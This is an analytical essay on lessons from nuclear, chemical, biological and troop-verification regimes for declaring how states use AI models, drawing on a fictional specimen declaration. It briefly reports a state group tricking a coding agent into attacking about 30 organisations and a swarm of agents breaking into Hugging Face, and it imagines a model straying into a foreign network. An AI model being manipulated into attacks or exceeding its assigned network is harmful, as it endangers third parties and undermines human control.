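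The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes a West German government divided over whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Finance minister Franz Josef Strauß promised to fight the treaty, and an American diplomat reported that none of the 50 or 60 top politicians and officials supported it. Foreign minister Willy Brandt argued in July 1968 that the "credibility of our détente policy" depended on joining. He signed the NPT as chancellor in November 1969, a first step in the policy that led to a treaty with Moscow in 1970. West Germany did not ratify the NPT until 1975.

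So relations improved years before inspection under the NPT could have reassured anyone. Brandt's policy also included accepting Europe's post-war borders, which probably mattered more to the Soviet Union. If the signature itself helped, that may be partly because Bonn gave up an option that many of its politicians wanted to keep, after a public quarrel that Soviet diplomats could follow in the newspapers. A government would give up much less by having its embassy hand over a confidential list of AI users, and a rival would learn correspondingly less about that government's intentions.

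### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons partly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless a state intends it for "purposes not prohibited" and holds types and quantities that fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack, and law enforcement. Chlorine, for example, may be used to treat water, but the convention bans its use as a weapon although it is not on any of the convention's lists of controlled chemicals.

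Those lists, called schedules, sort chemicals partly by how much peaceful use they have. Schedule 1 includes sarin and other agents with almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which ink makers use and which can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War weapon that factories now use in large amounts to make plastics. Companies report to a national authority, which sends declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors give a plant a few days' notice, stay one to four days, and check its equipment, records and sometimes samples against the declaration. Before the pandemic they made around 240 visits a year.

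The most direct comparison between these arrangements and AI comes from Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University review that grew out of a two-day research event in April 2026. They argue that dual use is a harder problem for AI than for sarin, which has no civilian use, because an inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of testing whether a substance is present. This is right about sarin but oversimplifies the convention, since most of its industrial inspections concern chemicals with ordinary commercial uses. Inspectors can check those chemicals because quantity is a clue to purpose. A plant that makes far more thiodiglycol than its ink business could use would raise suspicion. It is hard to think of a similar clue for the network analysts in the specimen declaration, who could attack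 a foreign network with about as much computing power as they use to defend their own.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well for declared weapons but not for undeclared ones. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The following March, a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

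For such cases, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that such powers go unused when a great power backs the violator, so they propose that anomalies in the use of computing power should trigger an AI inspection automatically. Governments would then not have to make an accusation, but somebody would still have to define an anomaly in advance, and the United States and China would each want a say in the definition.

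### Germs

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Its test resembles the one for chemicals, but the convention has no routine inspections and no agency to carry them out. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

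Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange yearly confidence-building returns, which they agreed on in 1986 and extended in 1991. The returns cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons work. They are probably the closest existing thing to a use declaration, because each state reports what its facilities are for and nobody checks. In most years fewer than half the members filed one, and the share has only recently reached about half. States that don't file face no formal consequences. Not filing is also weak evidence of bad intentions, because many of these states lack the staff or have little to report.

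The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official texts, yet it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history and expanded it after signing. Much of the work was done by Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. This gave tens of thousands of people a plausible reason to grow bacteria. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. From 1987 Moscow filed its yearly returns while the programme continued. The British and Americans learned the programme's real size from defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that it had existed.

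A filed return was therefore no sign that a state was honest. The Soviet case also shows why an inventory would have helped little. Bacteria multiply, so a laboratory can grow enough for a weapon from a vial it is entitled to own, and no quantity of a germ can serve as a threshold the way eight kilograms of plutonium does. Inspectors might have asked why a vaccine producer needed such large fermenters, or why the army guarded it, but they could not have relied on weighing its frozen stocks.

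### Troops

The Vienna Document, first agreed in 1990, is a set of political commitments among the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Under the 2011 version, a state gives 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, stating its purpose, place and dates. Larger exercises are open to foreign observers, and each state must accept up to three short inspections a year. A state that holds a surprise exercise to test its own troops' readiness need announce it only when it begins.

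Russia repeatedly described its military build-ups near Ukraine as exercises. When it gathered forces there in spring 2021, its defence minister called the activity a readiness check and in April ordered troops back to their bases, though much of the equipment stayed. The build-up resumed in the autumn. In February 2022 Russia and Belarus held an exercise called Allied Resolve, which they said was below the Vienna Document's threshold for notification, while NATO estimated that about 30,000 Russian troops were in Belarus. Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activities to demand an explanation, but Russia did not attend the meeting that followed. On 15 February Russia announced that some units were returning to base after completing their drills, and on 24 February it invaded.

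Foreign governments had plenty of facts about the deployment. Commercial satellites photographed the tents, field hospitals and armour, and newspapers printed the pictures. The American and British governments concluded, largely from their own intelligence about Russian plans, that an attack was coming. Several European governments, and for a long time Ukraine's, thought Russia was more likely bluffing. The rules did produce one useful signal by putting Russia's refusal to explain itself on record, but governments could read that refusal as either bullying or preparation for an attack.

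There is a serious case for borrowing from the Vienna Document. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) argues that rivals are unlikely to open their military software to each other but might be willing to disclose where they deploy the hardware that carries it. If a state sends a drone with AI navigation to its border, its neighbour may care more about why the drone is there than about how well the software works. He points to cyber security, where OSCE states agreed on sixteen voluntary measures between 2013 and 2016, including exchanges of doctrine. Even unfriendly states are likely to share that much, though they resist letting others observe their cyber exercises.

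Miotto is probably right about what states will agree to share. But he limits his proposal to AI in the kinds of equipment the Vienna Document covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft, so it would miss a model that serves a cyber unit from a data centre, where there is no vehicle for a neighbour to see. The winter of 2021–22 also suggests that seeing the equipment is not enough, because troops already in place for an exercise can be ordered to invade.

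### What made a declared purpose believable

| What the regime covers | What inspectors can count | Time from permitted to forbidden use | Outside checks on site | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Days to a year | Routine | Strong at declared sites; missed undeclared ones in Iraq |
| Chemicals | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Probably days to weeks | Routine | Declared stocks destroyed; undeclared agents used |
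| Germs | Very little, because cultures grow | Days to weeks | None | A vast secret programme in a leading member state |
| Troops | Soldiers and vehicles | Hours, once in place | A few visits a year | A false purpose maintained until the attack |

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed, and the agreements also differ in their members and in what a member could gain by cheating. Russia could hardly have reassured anyone in 2022 under any rules, because it intended to attack. But its troops were easy to count and its declaration was still false, so being able to count forces is not enough when the final step is quick and the checks are few.

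Frontier models are hard to monitor by counting. Chips can be counted, and in principle so can the hours they run, but copies of a model cannot. A stolen kilogram of plutonium leaves a gap in the books, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. In this respect a model is more like anthrax than uranium. Counting chip-hours would reveal only large diversions. If the invented data centre at Eastport has 18,000 chips answering queries, a cyber unit using 180 of them would take up 1%, which could easily be mistaken for the ordinary rise and fall in the hospital's demand.

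Nuclear inspectors don't need to prove intent, because nuclear material diverted to "purposes unknown" counts against the state. Rivals could write the same rule for computing power, so that a state would be in breach if it could not account for every large block of chip time. This seems to be the most useful lesson from safeguards, but the rule would fall hardest on the military and intelligence work that governments least want to explain. It would also establish only that each block had an explanation, which could be as ambiguous as the purpose in the cyber entry.

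Some uses of a model may also change within hours, whereas the shortest conversion time for nuclear material in the IAEA's table is seven to ten days, and even that strained the agency's monthly checks.

On-site inspectors gave the nuclear and chemical regimes much of their credibility, and states have accepted very close inspection when they wanted an agreement badly enough. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. This worked because a missile has to leave by road. Inspectors could not monitor an AI model this way, because its answers to all users leave mixed together through a cable. They would have to examine the traffic itself to learn anything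 about its purpose, which is more intrusive when the model is used widely across the economy. The traffic at Eastport, for example, includes patients' records.

The Uppsala review is more useful on who should inspect. Its data cover 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an international body's inspectors 47.4% of the time, and those bodies were eight to nine times as likely to monitor remotely, for instance with cameras and seals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need a new inspectorate that continuously monitors things like electricity use, chip exports and cloud traffic, with visits as a backstop. For a declaration exchanged only between Washington and Beijing, the data point towards mutual inspection. But the figures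 describe what negotiators wrote into treaties and don't show which arrangements caught cheats.

All ten clauses in the data that forbid interfering with another state's satellites and other national means of surveillance come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven that forbid concealment. Two rivals could adopt similar clauses for data centres without letting anyone inside, though satellites would show them buildings and power lines, not users.

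Staffing would be a problem for any inspectorate. According to the review, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. It adds that the 1997 chemical inspection rules still largely work because chemical weapons have barely changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months and rules for inspecting AI would have to change with them.

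Even an honest state could make a declaration that turns out to be wrong. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system built openly for a clear purpose may still produce unexpected results, which an adversary could misread as deliberate. Declared uranium doesn't pose this problem, because it stays in its drum until somebody moves it. Suppose the model at Eastport were told to test the armed forces' own network and followed a connection into a foreign one. The foreign government would see an attack, and the declaring state would have to persuade it that the cyber entry had been true.

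## What do governments and companies now disclose about how AI models are used?

No state is publicly known to have sent a rival anything like the Eastport declaration. Companies and governments publish a fair amount about how people use AI, but they write it for customers, taxpayers and regulators, so a foreign ministry has to infer what it can.

### What companies publish

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, began publishing its Economic Index in February 2025. For the first edition, it used software to sort by kind of work about a million conversations from the free and individual paid versions of Claude. About 37% concerned computing, mostly writing and repairing software, and about 10% concerned writing and editing. Later editions added figures by country and a sample of traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own products.

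OpenAI published a similar study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in September 2025. By July 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week. More than 70% of their messages were unrelated to work, and about 4% concerned programming. The gap between that 4% and Anthropic's 37% is mostly because the two companies have different customers, so neither study is a good guide to AI use in general.

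OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures also don't show how governments use AI. OpenAI studied only consumer accounts, and Anthropic sells American national-security agencies a separate set of models, Claude Gov, whose use does not appear in its samples. An analyst in Beijing could use the Economic Index to estimate how heavily American programmers depend on Claude, but the minister from the opening example would learn nothing from it about a cyber unit.

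Companies also publish reports on users who break their rules, and these do name governments. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft described five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups mostly wanted help with translation, research on targets and debugging code. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding tool into attacking about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. The Chinese government rejected the accusation.

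Misuse reports like these come closer than any usage study to identifying which government used which model and for what. But they mostly cover adversaries of the company's home country. If an American agency used the same models for hacking, it would probably be a customer in good standing, and no misuse report would mention it. Rivals mainly learn from the reports how much the companies can see, which may persuade their hackers to hide better or switch to models they can download and run themselves.

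*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each makes public about its flagship model. Four indicators concern capabilities and five concern usage data, such as how much people use the model and for what kinds of task. Another seven, grouped under "impact", concern who the users are and which products rely on the model. The table gives the scores for seven of the best-known companies.

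| Company | Capabilities | Usage data | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 60% | 29% |
| Google | 25% | 0% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 20% | 14% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 14% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 40% | 25% | 29% |

The averages understate the difference because the capability indicators are strict. To earn full marks, a company must, besides publishing results, release the code and prompts behind its tests, which only two companies did, and measure how far the test questions overlap with its training data, which none did. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but none published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Of the seven companies in the table, only Anthropic scored higher on usage data than on capabilities.

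IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, also raise the usage averages. Without them, the average falls to 13% for usage data and 18% for impact, while the capabilities average falls only to 36%. Part of their lead probably comes from the way Wan and colleagues award some points to a company that says it lacks the information and names who has it. Both companies explain that they do not know how intensively their customers use the models. A state declaring its AI use would be in a similar position if its ministries ran models on their own machines without telling anyone what they used them for.

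The index can also make companies seem more open about how their models are used than they are. Its "downstream" domain, which covers everything after release, has the highest average score of the three domains, at about 49%, against 46% for the model itself and 27% for the resources used to build it. Companies earned many of those downstream points by publishing rules. All 13 disclose which uses they permit and prohibit, but a rule against helping with cyberattacks doesn't show whether customers used the models for them.

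One of the impact indicators requires a company to disclose its five largest government contracts for the model. Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI scored zero on impact, so none of them met this requirement. Foreign governments can sometimes learn about such contracts from other sources. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But a contract shows the customer and the price, and often describes the work only vaguely.

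It is hard to tell whether disclosure is improving, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The average score fell from 58 to about 40, but Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), written while the 2025 edition was still the latest, advises caution about the drop because of those changes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that downstream impact had the worst score in the 2024 edition, 15%. The 29% for impact in 2025 does not show progress, because Wan and colleagues kept only one of the seven impact indicators from earlier editions.

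*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also proposes that websites that host models for download, and services that run them for others, could publish regular figures on how many people use each model. This would help most with models whose weights are public, such as Alibaba's and DeepSeek's, because their developers cannot list the users. However, download counts would reveal little about how much a military uses a model, because a unit needs to download it only once.

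### What governments publish at home

Three public registers come nearest to official declarations of use.

| Register | Who reports | What an entry contains | How often | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories of AI use cases | Civilian agencies | Agency, purpose, outputs, stage of development, whether the agency built or bought the system, safeguards for sensitive uses | Yearly | Which public services are coming to depend on AI |
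| EU database of high-risk AI systems | Companies that sell such systems; public bodies that use them | Supplier, intended purpose, countries of sale, whether it is still on the market | On entering the market, then as details change | Where sensitive products are on sale |
| China's filings for generative AI | Companies that offer it to the public in China | Name of the model, company, province, filing number and date | Lists updated several times a year | Which companies have permission to serve the public |

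The United States publishes the fullest inventories of government AI use. President Trump ordered agencies to compile them in December 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. For 2024, 37 agencies reported more than 1,700 uses, over twice as many as the year before. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest hospital network, reported more than 200 of them. Its list is the closest real equivalent to the hospital entry in the specimen. The entries give the operator and purpose and, for uses that affect people's rights or safety, some information about the controls. They rarely include the model version and don't include the data centre where the model runs.

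The inventories have no equivalent of the specimen's cyber entry because they leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Foreign analysts can therefore read about the uses that worry them least. They might still learn something useful to an attacker, such as which benefits office has automated part of its work. That risk is small, and American officials have accepted it to inform their own citizens.

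The EU database of high-risk AI products is still mostly a plan, because the registration duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It will cover areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but the public will not be able to see the police and border-control entries. Suppliers will state what their systems are *intended* to do. The database therefore has the same weakness as the system cards that Shoker and colleagues discussed, because a ministry could use a general-purpose model that never appears in it as a high-risk product.

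Chinese companies must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they offer a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. It requires a safety assessment that covers the training data and the model's answers to test questions, but publishes only a list of the registered services. A separate Chinese register, for software that generates or alters images, voices and text, includes a short statement of each algorithm's main purpose, such as producing customer-service replies. Both systems exist mainly to control what the Chinese public sees, so they do not cover services that companies or the armed forces use only internally. Foreign researchers learn more about Chinese military interest in AI from the army's published requests for tenders, which describe what a unit hopes to buy. That may differ from what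 it later uses.

Governments sometimes disclose military uses when they have something to promote. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a website that would give about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to Google's Gemini models for unclassified office work such as research and drafting documents. The press release identified the model family, operator, class of user and purpose, which are more than half of the items on the specimen form. By contrast, NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* could cite only media reports for the use of Anthropic's technology in American operations in Venezuela and Iran.

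According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Trump administration is also considering whether to require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI models. The rule is unrelated to reassurance. It would show Washington how much the American economy relies on a rival's technology. If the results became public, Beijing would learn this too, including which American companies it could hurt by withdrawing support or tampering with an update.

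### Promises among many states

Diplomatic documents on military AI cover the uses that the domestic registers omit, but in much more general terms. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The endorsing states promise to give their military AI explicit and well-defined uses, to make its design and documentation transparent to their own defence personnel, and to publish appropriate information about how they are carrying out the declaration.

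So an endorsing state has to decide and record what each system is for, which is most of the work of a use declaration. It doesn't have to show this record to anyone abroad, and it decides for itself what is appropriate to publish. The February text also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped this.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced broader statements. The United States and China both supported the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a blueprint that recommended confidence-building measures in general terms, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. The United States and China, whose declarations would matter most, did not sign.

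The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, with Russia and North Korea voting against. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the voluntary replies mostly dealt with principles. A more specific resolution the following year encouraged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that nuclear command systems that use AI remain under human control. The United States and Russia voted against it. Even full compliance would have produced only policy statements, without disclosing which systems use AI or what they do.

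### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made their first direct pledge to each other about AI use in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Under this pledge, a model could still interpret satellite data for a missile warning or rank a president's options, and either might shape the decision. Neither government described how its own system works, and each would have trouble observing the other's, as Lamberth and Scharre pointed out about nuclear command in general.

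Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that might threaten national security. Bessent explained that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

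Xi visited the White House a few days later. The American fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with an exchange due by November. It also announced a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese account was looser, saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI must stay under human control. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

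Bessent's phrase about opacity could apply to more than he proposed. A government would use an incident channel after something had gone wrong, or seemed to have, while a use declaration would cover periods when nothing has happened but a rival is wondering what a data centre is for. The two could work together. If the Eastport model strayed from its own armed forces' network into a foreign one, the declaring state could call at once to say that it was an accident. The other side would find this a little more believable if it already had a copy of the cyber entry. Otherwise, the caller would be revealing the unit's existence and asking for trust at the same time.

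Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, thinks the advantage of the proposed US-China alert channel is that it needs no strategic trust beforehand. In Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, he says that named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures could help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. The same article gives reasons for doubt. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The proposed system also leaves out private companies, and a government can't give notice of an incident that a company has not yet noticed or reported. A company's agents were behind the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which was carried out by a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents.

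Lonergan treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, since they limit neither country's AI and include no means of enforcement or verification. That seems right, so they should not count as failures for lacking inspectors. But they lack content even as confidence-building measures, because the September documents have nothing comparable to the Vienna Document's rules on which exercises require notice and what the notice must contain.

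Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the dialogue would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the alert channel, according to Mint. Only the aim of keeping human judgment in control concerns how models are used, since testing covers what they can do. That aim became the subject of the Shenzhen understanding.

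### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI means superintelligence. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

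These are different promises. "Any military decisions" would include choosing which radio signals to record or which truck to repair first, and armed forces already let software make such choices. A promise about "major" operations would leave out most of what frightens the minister, because a team that quietly studies a foreign power grid has not launched anything. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the 2024 nuclear statement, because an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is still involved. The 300 analysts of the Network Defence Wing could use Heron-3 to break into a foreign network and comply with at least the narrower versions, as long as one of them entered the final command.

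VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. The omission is weak evidence that Beijing never agreed to what Bessent described. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* lists other matters missing from Beijing's readout, including the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, which plainly mattered to both governments. Chinese officials may have preferred not to publish a promise whose wording they had not settled.

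It is hard to prove that a country has broken an unwritten promise. If a Chinese system struck a ship on its own next year, Beijing could say that it had agreed only to the general principle, or that the strike was not a major operation. Washington could make the same excuses for an American system.

Trump made a broader announcement on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he repeated at the same press conference that whoever wins at super intelligence wins. On 16 November, his Commerce Department had tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips,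 including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The guardrails may still be sincere, since rivals often manage a danger together while competing in other areas, but a government in that position has little reason to volunteer a list of its military customers.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make. He added that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or worsen a war. Nobody has published a list of the decisions reserved for humans. With such a list, each of the two governments could declare which systems are involved in those decisions and which officers must approve them, much as Shoker and colleagues suggested naming the officials who approve worrying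 uses.

Talks between the American and Chinese armed forces have gone further on more familiar dangers than on AI. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. At the start of December, days before a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, they were still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Progress was slow because American officials disagreed among themselves. Aircrews who fly too close to each other can film the encounter, which gives both sides footage to argue about, but if an officer in a command post accepts a model's recommended target without reading further, the other side sees the strike and not how the model was used.

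## What do national-security exemptions leave out?

A rival would most like to know whether a state is using frontier models to break into foreign networks, choose targets, analyse intelligence, plan operations or run its nuclear forces. Almost every law that makes governments or companies report on AI exempts these uses. The wording of the exemptions varies from place to place, which affects how much a foreign reader can still infer.

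### The exemptions in law

The EU's AI Act has one of the broadest national-security exemptions. Article 2(3) excludes systems that anyone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of body does so. A company that runs a targeting system for an army is therefore exempt for that system, just as the army is. Because of the word "exclusively", a system sold for both military and civilian uses is still covered for the civilian ones. In the specimen declaration, the act would cover the hospital entry but not the cyber entry, although both describe copies of the same model. Heron-3's developer would still have to keep documentation on the model for EU officials, including its intended tasks, but would not have to list the armies that use it.

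The exclusion's limits are also unclear because, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which is not. Suppose a government uses a model to look for terrorist plots in intercepted messages. Its intelligence service could call this national security and register nothing, while its police might have to register the same work in the non-public part of the EU database. The EU's highest court has held that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but this helps only if someone knows enough about the system to sue.

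The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, treats defence and national security differently in its Framework Convention on AI. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities will respect international law and democratic institutions (Council of Europe, 2024). A state may still apply the convention to its intelligence services. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether, which the European Commission (2025) attributes to the organisation's founding statute. Article 3(3) also excludes models still in development, unless their testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises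 the national-security clause as a blanket exemption, which the official commentary extends to private companies doing national-security work.

In the United States, the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) allows "limited exceptions" to the yearly inventories of AI use, which cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any "national security system" elsewhere in the government. American law (44 U.S.C. 3552) defines such a system mainly by what it does. The definition includes systems used for intelligence, for codes and codebreaking, for commanding military forces and as part of weapons, along with others that are critical to military or intelligence missions, but not those used for routine business such as payroll. The uses that agencies may leave out are therefore close to the ones the minister wants to know about.

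For about nineteen months the United States partly filled this gap. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum-25, which came with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework prohibited national-security agencies from using AI in some ways and required extra safeguards for other uses, called "high-impact". FedScoop gave casualty estimates and the detection of people's emotional states as examples of prohibited uses, though the framework allowed both under certain conditions. The framework also barred agencies from removing humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies had to make an annual inventory of their high-impact uses, as DataGuidance noted. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2024), reported that it was also building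 an internal inventory of the department's AI uses. No agency seems to have published an inventory.

President Trump replaced the Biden memorandum on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it and "associated guidance", which most naturally includes the framework and its inventory. Section 3(c) orders a new policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September, with reporting requirements that follow the civilian rules as far as appropriate. Section 3(d) orders a classified annex by the same date. No public version of the policy seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether American agencies still have to list their high-impact uses.

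Critics disagree about how much the new memorandum changed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy group, accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. He and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, both note in separate assessments there that the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for how their people use AI. That may work well inside the government, but it produces no record that an outsider could read.

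State laws on frontier AI have a different kind of gap. California's, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the "character and justification" of any redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the full text for five years. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's closely. For use transparency, the Californian law's definition of the catastrophic risks that developers must assess probably matters more than the redactions. It excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so developers need not describe the Pentagon's lawful use at all.

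China's main rules on generative AI, the 2023 Interim Measures, need no military exemption because Article 2 already leaves out companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that merely releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as a public service. He added that regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service, so Beijing may know a good deal about models that its armed forces then download. Beijing does not have to disclose how the armed forces use those models.

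One advantage of California's rule over the others is that readers can see where something is missing. Someone who finds no cyber unit in an EU or Chinese register can't tell whether the unit does not exist or did not have to register.

### What is public about the exempt uses

Outsiders piece together military and intelligence uses of AI from contracts, court rulings, tenders and leaks. The American record is fuller than the Chinese one, mostly because the Pentagon buys from companies that publicize their work and take disputes to court.

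Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it was the first company to put a frontier model on classified American networks. It also published exceptions to its usage rules that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, including early warning of military activity. It kept its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations. A year later it introduced the Claude Gov models, which refuse less often when they handle classified material. Defence and national-security agencies reportedly used Claude for "intelligence analysis, operational planning, and cyber operations", according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026), a briefing for Congress. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Google, Meta and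 OpenAI once banned military use of their models but later dropped the bans, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*.

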